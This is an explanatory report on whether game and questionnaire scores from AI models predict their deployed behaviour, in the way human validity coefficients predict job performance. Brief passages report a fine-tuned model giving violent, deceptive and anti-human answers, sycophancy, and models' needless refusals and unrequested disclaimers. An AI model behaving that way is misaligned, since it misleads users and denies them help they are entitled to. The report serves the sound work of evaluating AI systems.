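# How inferring a test's validity differs between human test-takers and AI models

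## What a validity coefficient says about people and what it assumes

Employers give psychological tests because the scores may predict how people will later behave at work. Industrial psychologists call the test score the predictor and the later behavior the criterion. They judge a test by its validity coefficient, which is the correlation between predictor and criterion across many people. Courts look at the same kind of evidence when a rejected applicant challenges a test.

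Researchers and companies now test AI models similarly. They put a model through a game or a staged dilemma and infer from its choices how it will act once people rely on it. This inference follows the logic of human testing, which depends on some easily overlooked facts about people, such as that there are a great many of them and that nobody can restart a person from the same state.

### What the correlation measures

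A correlation is calculated from pairs of values, one pair for each person. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the scores of 668 people who took both of the main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. We subtract the average SAT score from each person's SAT score, do the same for the ACT, and multiply the two differences. The average of these products is the covariance, which is positive when people who score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other.

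The covariance here is 575.6, a figure that depends on the units of both tests and means little alone. Dividing it by the two standard deviations (the typical distance of a score from its average) removes the units:

r = cov(X,Y) / (σx σy) = 575.6 / (186.8 × 4.66) = .66

The result always lies between −1 and 1. Zero means that no straight line relates the two columns, though a curve still might.

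Two academic tests resemble each other closely. A test and a year of work do not, and a correlation of .30 between them would be respectable. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, translate such numbers into chances. The heights of fathers and sons correlate at .40, which means that a man whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average himself. When both sets of scores follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, the chance that a person in the top half of the test lands in the top half of the outcome is

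P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .30 this gives about 60%, where a coin toss gives 50%.

The formula can be derived geometrically. With both scores in standard units, the outcome is Y = rX + √(1−r²)E, where E is the part of the outcome that the test doesn't predict. If we plot each person with X on one axis and E on the other, the points form a round cloud, so a person is equally likely to lie in any direction from its center. People with above-average X fill half the plane, or 180 degrees. People with above-average Y fill another half, tilted relative to the first, and the two halves overlap across 90 + arcsin(r) degrees. With r = .30 the overlap is 107.5 degrees, or 60% of 180, so 60% of people with above-average X also have above-average Y.

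Forecasts of extreme outcomes look even weaker. In a table by Liu and colleagues, when the correlation is .36, a person whom the predictor places in the top tenth has a 25% chance of ending up in the top tenth on the outcome. That is two and a half times the base rate, but three in four such people still fall short of the top tenth. A coefficient of this size is useful over many decisions. An employer who hires 100 people from the top half of a test with r = .30 gets about 60 above-average workers instead of the 50 expected by chance, but can predict little about any one of them.

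### Reliability and attenuation

A person's test score can vary from one occasion to the next because they slept badly or got an unlucky set of questions. *Classical Measurement Errors*, from the same textbook, defines a person's true score as the average over all possible measurements of that person. Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, or the share of the variation between people that would reappear on a second measurement. To estimate it, psychologists often test people twice and correlate the two sets of scores.

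Outcome measures are not perfectly reliable either. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli measured how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute in each of four weeks. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that one week's figure had a reliability of .80 and the four weeks together reached .95. Supervisors' ratings, the usual criterion, are much less reliable. Agreement between two raters of the same employee is about .61 for ordinary jobs and .46 for managerial ones.

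Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that it falls when people differ little, even if the measurement error stays the same. If the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 4/5, or .80. In a more similar group, with a variance of 1 between people, the same test has a reliability of .50. So an effect that nearly everyone shows can be useless for ranking people. One example is the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the color of a word's letters when the word spells a different color. It appeared in every attempt of one large replication project, and such uniformity leaves little difference to rank people by.

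Noise in either column pulls the correlation toward zero. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

r observed = r true × √(rxx × ryy)

Here rxx is the reliability of the predictor and ryy is the reliability of the criterion. If the true correlation is .50 and the reliabilities are .80 for the test and .60 for the ratings, a researcher will observe a correlation of about .35. Solving the formula for the true correlation recovers the .50. Personnel psychologists usually correct only for the criterion, because an employer has to hire with the test as it is, including its errors.

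Correcting a correlation for unreliability can give values far from the true one when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation with a true correlation of .80, in which the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

### Restricted range

A lack of spread among the people tested lowers a correlation as well. Height helps in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it separates good players from bad ones less well than it would in the general population. Psychologists call this restricted range. Suppose an employer has hired on the test itself, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Then

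r restricted = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

With r = .50 among applicants and u = .70, the correlation among the people hired is about .37. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) puts the average u at around .70 for cognitive ability tests and around .90 for personality tests. Analysts can reverse this formula too if they know u. The main recent dispute about human validity concerns what they did when they did not know it.

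### The current human figures

A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard reference for two decades, and it put cognitive ability tests near the top, at .51. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reexamined the evidence and lowered most of the figures by .10 to .20. The table shows three of these figures. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. Conscientiousness is the personality trait of being orderly and dependable.

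| Predictor of job performance | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Value that about nine settings in ten exceed | Chance of top-half performance after a top-half score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .21 | .02 | 57% |

(The last column applies the arcsine formula to the revised estimates.)

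Much of the fall comes from removing a correction for narrowed score ranges. To estimate how much a range has narrowed, an analyst needs the spread of scores among applicants, which is available only from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. About 80% of the studies in these pooled analyses tested people who already had the job. Most of those employees had been hired by other means, so their scores on the new test varied almost as much as applicants' scores would. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring on another measure narrows the range noticeably only if that measure correlates at about .70 or more with the test, and different kinds of predictors rarely reach .50. Earlier analysts nonetheless applied the correction derived from applicant studies to every study. If a study finds a validity of .25 and the analyst assumes u = .70, the corrected figure is .35,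 but the extra .10 is an artifact if the range never narrowed.

The work has also changed. The older figures for cognitive ability come from studies at least fifty years old, many of them in manufacturing. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an observed correlation of .16 and a corrected one of .22. Sackett and colleagues mention as a possible reason that employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of performance, and these depend less on cognitive ability. If that is right, a test's validity can change without any change to the test.

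Oh and colleagues object that a lack of data on range restriction does not mean there was none, and that there is no compelling evidence that restriction is milder in studies of current employees. The original team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favor correction wherever the data exist and think strong restriction is uncommon in the studies at issue. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) add in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the revised ranking compares corrected values with uncorrected ones, so a gap between two tests may come from the correction alone.

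The ranking of tests may well change again, but the dispute matters less than it seems to for judging how well a test forecasts conduct. A full return to .51 for cognitive ability would raise the last column of the table from 60% to 67%. The variation across settings is a bigger reason for caution. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure for structured interviews as .42 plus or minus .24. They also find that tests close to the job, such as work samples and questions about job knowledge, tend to predict better than measures of general traits. Combining six common predictors gives a validity of .61 on the revised figures.

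A validity coefficient also depends on the choice of criterion. In the 1980s, the US Army had soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people do their best for a short time when someone is watching. A record of many ordinary months instead measures their typical effort, which Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict less well.

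### Six assumptions behind the coefficient

These figures mean little unless certain assumptions about the people in the studies are true, six of which matter for the comparison with AI.

1. The test measures the same attribute in everyone. If a question taps honesty in one applicant and reading skill in another, their scores do not belong in the same column. Psychologists call the required condition measurement invariance.

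2. There are many separate people from a definable population. The chance error in a correlation is roughly (1−r²)/√(n−1), where n is the number of people. At r = .30 that is about .09 with 100 people and .30 with ten, which is as large as the correlation itself. The correction for restricted range also needs a known pool of applicants, since u compares the people hired with that pool.

3. Differences between people survive changes of wording and occasion. Somebody who comes out as more careful than a colleague on Monday's form should come out as more careful on Thursday's, when the questions are different. Otherwise the variation comes mostly from the form or the day, and reliability collapses.

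4. Nobody can be copied or reset. A person who takes a test twice remembers the first time, so the endless repetitions in the definition of a true score are a thought experiment. Psychologists study many people once or twice each because they cannot study one person a thousand times from the same starting point.

5. Each person yields an outcome of their own. When a test misjudges one cashier, the mistake has no bearing on the cashier at the next till. With 100 hires and a 60% chance for each, independent misses will usually leave the employer with between 50 and 70 above-average workers. That narrow band depends on the misses being separate events.

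6. The person tested is the person who later acts. People learn and age, but the woman who sat the test in March is the one who turns up in September, with most of her habits intact.

Human testing only partly satisfies these assumptions. Translated tests sometimes violate the first, and the fifth holds less well when coworkers pick up each other's habits. But these departures are usually small enough that psychologists treat the basic picture as sound and correct for them.

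### How a language model produces its answers

Most of the AI systems now taking such tests are language models or agents built on them. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The probabilities depend on the text and on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training and stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

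To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network on the longer text and draws again, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

The text a model receives is its prompt. A company that deploys a model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before anything a user writes. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything it takes into account in a conversation has to fit within that limit. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so each conversation starts from the same point unless the company has added a memory, which is a store of notes that software copies into later prompts.

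People use "the model" to mean several different things, so this report gives a few terms fixed meanings. A model is one released version of a set of trained weights. If the developer changes the weights and releases the result, that is a different model, even if the product keeps its name. A configuration is a model together with its system prompt, tools, memory and sampling settings. An instance is one conversation or task that a configuration carries out, and a company can run many instances at once from identical weights. A propensity is the probability that a configuration shows a given behavior in a given context.

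### An invented example

Suppose a purchasing company wants AI agents to negotiate delivery terms with its suppliers. The company worries that an agent will make a deal and then drop it when a better offer arrives, so it has the agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma before deployment. The company and its numbers are made up.

In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Over many rounds with the same partner, a player can lose more from a betrayal than they gain, because the partner can retaliate.

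The agent plays 200 rounds and cooperates in 164, so its predictor score is .82. The criterion is the share of agreements that the company's agents keep over their first 50,000 negotiations.

If the negotiators were human, the company could have 300 of them play the game, follow each for a year, and correlate their scores with their records of kept agreements. If r were .30, a negotiator in the more cooperative half would have a 60% chance of being in the more dependable half. But the agent gives the company only one pair of values, so both standard deviations are zero and r is undefined. To compute a correlation, the company needs more units, which could be other models, other prompts for the same model, or the thousands of instances it is about to run.

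## What counts as the test-taker and whether its score means the same thing

Before the purchasing company collects the additional pairs of values it needs, it has to decide what its existing score of .82 describes. A human negotiator's score obviously belongs to that person, but an AI agent's score could belong to the weights, the configuration, the persona that the prompt evoked, or the single instance that played the 200 rounds. The choice determines what a claim of validity covers and who can rely on it.

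### Four candidates

If the weights are the test-taker, the claim covers everything anyone builds on them. A developer could then publish one cooperation score, and every customer could rely on it, whatever instructions they added. People often read tables of model scores this way.

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whom a user addresses in a conversation with a language model. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the answer that it is the model. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he does so because a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for one character to fit it. An employer can accept that the model is abstract, but the variation in behavior is a serious problem. Suppose the agent cooperates in 82% of rounds under one system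 prompt and 40% under another. The weights then have only an average cooperation rate, which depends on how often customers use each prompt.

A claim about the configuration is narrower. It covers only how the agent the company tested will act on the job if the setup stays the same. The company can check that, and a supplier or an insurer could rely on it too. Other customers learn little from the claim because they will write their own prompts, and it stops applying when the company edits its prompt.

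A persona is a stable character, with recognizable values and habits, that a model adopts because of its training and prompt. The usual persona is the helpful assistant. A claim about a persona would cover every configuration in which that character is active. This would help a developer who has trained the character and wants to vouch for it across many products.

Some evidence suggests that personas are real enough to test. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin review, had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In one model, Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main dimension separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like ghost and nomad, and it was nearly the same in all three models. If a few dimensions describe most characters, a tester might be able to score a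 few personas instead of thousands of prompts.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They altered only the model's stored internal record of its earlier turns. When they asked the unaltered version ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered version always called itself a language model. This is preliminary work on one model, but it suggests the persona is a state inside the computation that shapes later answers.

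In practice, it is hard to know which persona is active. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant only playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed deeply into the character does not. The two may sound alike in a short test. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that a character's boundaries don't match those of a model or a conversation. A person or another model can imitate Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and Claude can lose its usual manner halfway through an exchange.

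Chalmers favors something close to the single instance. He identifies the user's partner with the conversation and its memory, because providers may process successive turns of one conversation on servers in different states, and one server handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this partner to an online shopping cart, which a customer can use reliably even though no single machine holds it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of the computation are too loosely connected for any lasting partner to exist. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch and defend the view that the partner is the simulated character.

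Whoever is right about minds, the instance is the least useful choice of test-taker for forecasting. The instance that played the game ended with the last round and will never deal with a supplier unless the company continues that same conversation. A claim about it would apply only to one user for the rest of that conversation. The instance matters to the company only as a sample from its configuration, which will also generate the later conduct.

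So the configuration is the natural default test-taker for anyone about to deploy an agent. Another advantage is that it can be written down.

### Hard cases

The candidates disagree about when two systems count as the same test-taker.

| Case | Weights | Configuration | Persona | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, two system prompts | Same | Different | Same only if both prompts evoke it | Different |
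| The same weights at two providers | Same | Same only if all settings match | Probably the same | Different |
| An agent before and after months of stored memory | Same | Different | May have drifted | Different |
| A model and its fine-tuned derivative | Different | Different | May or may not survive | Different |

Two system prompts are the everyday case. Say the company ran the game under the instruction "You are playing a game with a partner" and will deploy the agent under "Get us the best delivery terms you can". Let S be the score, pT the tested configuration's true propensity to cooperate in the game, and pD the deployed configuration's propensity in the same game. Then

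pD = S + (pT − S) + (pD − pT)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more rounds. The second is the difference between the configurations, which no number of rounds under the test prompt can reduce or measure. The score is evidence about the deployed agent only if this difference is small or predictable. To check that, the company could run the game with the deployed prompt too, or try many prompts and see how much the scores vary. It would still need separate evidence that cooperating in a game correlates with keeping agreements.

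The assumption is usually safer with two providers. According to Beckmann and Butlin, when a conversation moves to a new server, the server normally reruns the transcript through the same weights and reaches the same internal states, apart from tiny rounding differences. But a second provider may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, add its own instructions or choose another temperature. The company can check for these differences cheaply by sending both providers the same few hundred prompts.

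Some products switch between a fast model and a slower one within a single conversation. Chalmers still counts one conversational partner, but Beckmann and Butlin count two because the incoming model can't use the outgoing model's stored states and must build its own from the transcript. A tester has a simpler reason to treat the two models separately, since different weights may have different propensities.

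Memory built up over months is a harder problem because it is part of the configuration. On a strict reading, the agent becomes a new configuration whenever it saves a note, so nobody can ever test the one that will act tomorrow. A usable claim therefore has to cover a range of memories. The company might test the agent with a sample of note files from agents that have already worked for half a year, including some with many notes about suppliers who broke their word. If the scores barely change, the claim can cover ordinary use. If they fall as notes accumulate, a fresh agent's score is a poor guide to an experienced one.

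Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of those examples. Beckmann and Butlin recount that Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to half of a set of evaluation questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Both kinds of model came from GPT-4o, so a buyer could not have used GPT-4o's own scores to tell which kind they had.

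### Measurement invariance

Settling on a test-taker leaves open whether its score reflects what the same score reflects in a person. That depends on measurement invariance, which has an exact definition:

P(X | attribute, group) = P(X | attribute)

Respondents' answers to the test (X) should not depend on their group once we account for how much of the attribute they have. For example, a Spaniard and a Canadian who are equally extraverted should be equally likely to agree with "I like to go to parties". If the Spaniard is more likely to agree, the item partly measures nationality.

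Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this definition from the psychometrician William Meredith and spell it out with a simple model of one answer:

Xi = αi + λi ξ + εi

The attribute is ξ. The loading λi is how strongly item i depends on it, αi is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and εi is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers check invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance further requires equal values of α. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) requires at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales, before anyone compares a language model's score with a human one.

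### How personality inventories fail the condition

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A good questionnaire includes opposed items, such as "I worry about things", which counts toward neuroticism, and "I keep my cool", which counts against it. A person who agrees with one should tend to disagree with the other.

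Language models often agree with both regular and reverse-worded test items. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item inventory. They put all answers on one five-point scale and subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the rest. The difference averaged near zero for people, and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

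These models are old now, but the problem has outlived them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item inventory that 20,993 people had also taken. They treated each model as one respondent and separated its trait, θ, from its bias toward one end of the scale, b. With m as the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's expected averages are

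ordinary items: θ + b
reversed items: 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ. A negative correlation ρ between the averages therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in the bias. The bias accounts for a share (1+ρ)/2 of the combined variance of trait and bias.

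For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among people, which gives a bias share of 9%, and +.68 among models, which gives 84%. Across all five traits, the bias share was 9–16% among people and 81–90% among models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of ρ for any trait.

The five-factor structure disappears too. People's answers to extraversion items rise and fall together but are mostly unrelated to their answers to conscientiousness items, so factor analysis sorts the items on a personality test into five distinct groups. In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues had each model fill in a 60-item inventory as 100 different invented people. None of the three models reproduced the five groups, although GPT-4 partly separated the opposed items.

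Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, hides both failures. It measures internal consistency, or how closely the items of a scale move together, and researchers often report it as the scale's reliability. In one condition it averaged .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, against .87 for people, although the five-factor model fitted the language models' answers badly. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will answer consistently if every item points the same way. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models' consistency fell as the proportion of reversed items rose (r = −.95, against −.41 for people). Alpha was .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but on balanced scales it fell sharply, to as low as −.52 on one task. The tendency to agree is also fairly stable within each model, at least within one type of test, so a scale can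 be highly reliable and still measure that tendency instead of what it was designed to measure.

*MindShift* (2025) illustrates the opposite reading. It calls the MMPI, a long clinical inventory, valid for language models partly because alpha was near .8. Its better evidence is that scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time when a prompt described a strong trait. This shows the inventory can detect an instruction to act a certain way, but a company wants to know how its agent acts without one.

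Games and other behavioral tasks have the same weakness. Some of the tasks that Meyer and colleagues used offer a choice between lotteries, and a model that prefers the option labeled B will look fond of risk if B is always the risky one. The purchasing company's result could have this problem too. Suppose "cooperate" was option A in all 200 rounds, and when the company swaps the labels and runs 200 more, the agent cooperates in 92 of them, or .46. The better estimate of the agent's cooperation is the average of .82 and .46, which is .64. The other .18 of the original score, half the difference between the two rates, came from a preference for the letter A.

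*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that failing invariance tells us little about a model, because invariance is hard to reach even between human cultures. The 2023 study gives this some support, since even the human answers scored .71 on an index where .95 is the usual threshold for a good fit, while GPT-4 scored .58. But human groups seldom differ so much that the correlation between opposed items changes sign.

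Better models also show less bias. On a scale where the average person's bias is 0.09, the ten proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested in spring 2026 averaged 0.23, and the open models averaged 0.48. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found configural invariance with humans for some models that were given data about real people and answered on their behalf, more often for Gemma-4-31B than for Qwen 3.5 Plus. This is the weakest form of invariance, and the finding applies to simulated people, not to the assistant that a company would deploy. Still, invariance seems to depend on the model and the test, so researchers will have to check it case by case.

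### The case against human tests and the reply

In a 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI altogether. Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists choose a population, write items for it, keep the items whose answers vary together in a sample of that population, and only then attach a meaning to the total score. A language model was never in that population. It can still produce a total, much as a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but nobody has repeated for models the steps that gave the total its meaning. The traits may not apply to models either, since psychologists derived them from differences among embodied, social creatures. Sühr and colleagues call it an ontological error to treat the model's total as a measurement of the human trait.

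They add that many studies could hardly have produced evidence against the idea that models have a human-like personality. Studies often find that a model's average scores are close to human averages, which lie near the middle of the scale. But a program that answers 4 out of 5 to every item can get a similar result. It scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on oppositely worded ones, which are reverse-scored, so with equal numbers of each its average is 3, close to the human average.

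A worked example uses the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among people, the item has a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains .60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6%.

This example is weaker than it looks because it depends on what counts as the test-taker. The 100 runs came from one model with the same instructions, so they differed only through random sampling and the effect of earlier answers on later ones. The answers to 18 of the 60 items never varied. One person who filled in the form a hundred times would probably not show five clear factors either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and list the choice of unit among the open problems. The study of 56 models supports their conclusion better because it compares models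 with one another, as psychologists compare people.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts most of the criticism but proposes keeping some psychological concepts as computational analogues, which preserve a trait's role in a theory and drop what depends on a human body or mind. The test item "I worry about the future" presupposes a self with something to fear. An analogue of conscientiousness could avoid that assumption. It might be the tendency to finish every part of a task and to report the parts left undone, which an observer can count.

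Lin treats an analogue as more than a label only if it meets two conditions from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues. The attribute must exist in the system, and changes in it must cause changes in the score. AI researchers can test the second condition more directly than researchers who test people, because nobody can raise a job applicant's conscientiousness by a fixed amount and give the test again. In language models, researchers have found directions in the internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and they can strengthen or weaken these directions. If the score on a sycophancy test changes accordingly, the test measures something in the model.

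The two sides disagree less than the position paper's title suggests, since Sühr and colleagues also want new traits defined for AI. They differ mostly over whether to keep using the names of human traits. Even Lin advises choosing labels cautiously, because people tend to assume that two things with the same name are the same.

A first attempt shows that traits can be derived from the models' own behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. He found five factors, which reappeared when he split the data. They were responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity, and none correlated reliably with a Big Five trait. But when he tested the same tendencies with short scenarios instead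 of direct statements, the models' rankings were unrelated to their rankings on the statements (average r = −.07). The self-descriptions were also only weakly related to how people rated the models' behavior, so a clean factor structure can still reflect how models describe themselves rather than how they behave.

### Borrowing a coefficient and computing a new one

Suppose a vendor gives a conscientiousness inventory to an AI agent and cites the validity coefficient of .21 found in people as evidence that the score predicts how well the agent will work. That coefficient comes entirely from people's scores paired with their outcomes. The vendor can apply it to the agent only if the inventory reflects conscientiousness in the agent as it does in people.

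If a test isn't invariant between people and a model, its validity can differ between them. When a test is related to an outcome only through the attribute it measures, its validity is the correlation between test and attribute times the correlation between attribute and outcome. Suppose open-mindedness correlates at .50 with some outcome. The item about inventiveness would then have a validity of .60 × .50 = .30 among people and .25 × .50, or about .13, among the runs of GPT-4. This assumes that open-mindedness correlates equally with the outcome in both groups, which invariance of the test doesn't guarantee. So invariance is necessary for applying a validity figure from people to a model, but even with invariance the figure may be wrong.

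A new coefficient doesn't depend on any of this. The company collects a score and an outcome for each of a stated set of units, correlates them, and checks the result on new units. It doesn't need to know what the score measures. For example, a preference for option A isn't evidence of cooperation, but it may predict quite well that an agent will favor the first supplier on a list. Lin's workflow similarly requires invariance for comparisons between humans and models but treats it as irrelevant to a study of a single model. Under that workflow, comparisons across models, versions or sets of prompts may also require it.

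Comparisons across models can go wrong even when the data include no humans. A correlation across two developers' models can come entirely from a difference between the developers, in which case it won't help a customer choose between two models from the same developer. Knowing why a score predicts behavior also helps in judging whether it will continue to do so. If the game works because it detects how an agent treats partners, there is some reason to expect it to keep working after the company rewrites the system prompt, but if it works because of a quirk in the labels, a new prompt may end the relationship.

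## How far models differ from one another and how far answers differ between prompts

Test scores can correlate with later behavior only if they vary from model to model. If the purchasing company tests 25 models and they all cooperate about equally often, their scores can't predict which of them will keep agreements. If the scores differ only because the test's one prompt happened to suit some models, the differences will disappear under the next prompt. So before computing a validity coefficient, the company needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the models rather than the prompt.

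### Splitting a score into its sources

Psychologists use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, to study how far a test result holds beyond the conditions of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that a tester usually wants to know how a model would do across all the questions, judges and days that would have served equally well. The test is only a sample of these, and the choice of questions, judge and day can each make the sample misleading.

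Researchers write the score as a sum. For one model, one item (a question, task or prompt) and one judge (the person or program that does the scoring),

score = average + model + item + judge + model×item + model×judge + item×judge + model×item×judge + chance

The model effect is how far a model's own average lies above or below the average of all models, and the item and judge effects work the same way. The model×item term is an interaction. It is large when models do much better or worse on particular items than their general level and the item's difficulty would lead us to expect. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores, and each one is a variance component. Reliability is then

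reliability = σ²model / (σ²model + σ²error)

σ²error = σ²model×item/nᵢ + σ²model×judge/nⱼ + σ²model×item×judge/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²chance/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. Hard items and harsh judges don't appear in the error because they lower every model's score equally and leave the ranking alone. They do count as error if the company compares a score with a fixed pass mark.

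The formula also shows that collecting more of one thing doesn't fix errors that come from another. For example, adding a thousand questions won't correct for a judge that favors one model. Without repeats, a tester also can't tell an interaction from luck, since a single surprising answer could be either. For this reason, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had AI judges score every answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of an earlier response, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

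### The purchasing company's data, twice

Suppose the company has many models each play 200 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that it could word the instructions in many ways. The prompts are the test items, and no judge is needed because a program counts the cooperative choices. The table gives invented variance components for the cooperation rate in two cases.

| | Prompts matter little | Prompts dominate |
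|---|---|---|
| Model | .0225 | .0025 |
| Prompt | .0009 | .0100 |
| Model×prompt | .0025 | .0225 |
| Chance, over 200 rounds | .0010 | .0010 |
| Reliability with one prompt | .87 | .10 |
| Reliability with ten prompts | .98 | .52 |

(The chance component is .7 × .3 / 200, for a model that cooperates with probability .7 in independent rounds.)

With a single prompt, the variance of the scores across models is .0260 in both cases, so the company couldn't tell which case it was in. Playing more rounds wouldn't help. In the second case, the reliability would stay at .10 even with unlimited rounds under one prompt, but using 38 different prompts would raise it to .80. If a model's general cooperativeness correlates at .50 with a perfectly measured outcome, scores from a one-prompt test will correlate with that outcome at about .47 in the first case and .16 in the second.

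The problem is worse when a test has a pass mark. In the second case, a score from one prompt estimates the model's general level with a standard error of √(.0100 + .0225 + .0010), or .18, so an agent that scores .82 could have a general cooperation rate below .50.

The analysis so far treats the model as the test-taker. If the company will deploy the agent with exactly the prompt it tested, the model×prompt interaction is part of what it wants to measure. Counting that variance in the numerator gives a reliability of (.0025 + .0225) / .0260, or .96. So the same data can have a reliability of .10 for a claim about models and .96 for a claim about model-prompt configurations.

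### What researchers have measured

Models may not have stable differences beyond a tendency to give high or low answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for other stable differences in 74.9 million word ratings. Ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is, and repeated each rating five times. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from differences between words that the models agreed on. Another 16.9% came from how particular models rated particular words, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. The remaining half came from chance and the models' general tendencies to rate toward one end of the scale.

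The 16.9% isn't noise, since simulated data without any interaction never gave more than 0.033%. It also formed a pattern, in which a model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models.

This is good evidence that models have individual characters, but it may not help someone rank them. A model×word effect counts as error in the formula for reliability and averages out of a model's overall score, though it would help a tester predict how a model treats a particular word. Kriegmair and Wulff didn't vary the wording of the instructions, so some of the pattern could come from their prompts. They also leave open whether the pattern predicts behavior.

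In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten different prompts to ask 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They collected 100 answers from each model to each prompt. A program counted the ideas and scored their originality.

| | Model | Prompt | Model×prompt | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
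| Originality | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Number of ideas | 51.3% | 4.2% | 10.8% | 33.7% |

With these shares, the formula shows that a tester should use more prompts rather than collect more answers to the same one. One answer to one prompt ranks the models on originality with a reliability of .64. A hundred answers to that prompt raise the reliability to .77, while one answer to each of ten prompts raises it to .95. For the number of ideas, the three figures are .54, .82 and .92.

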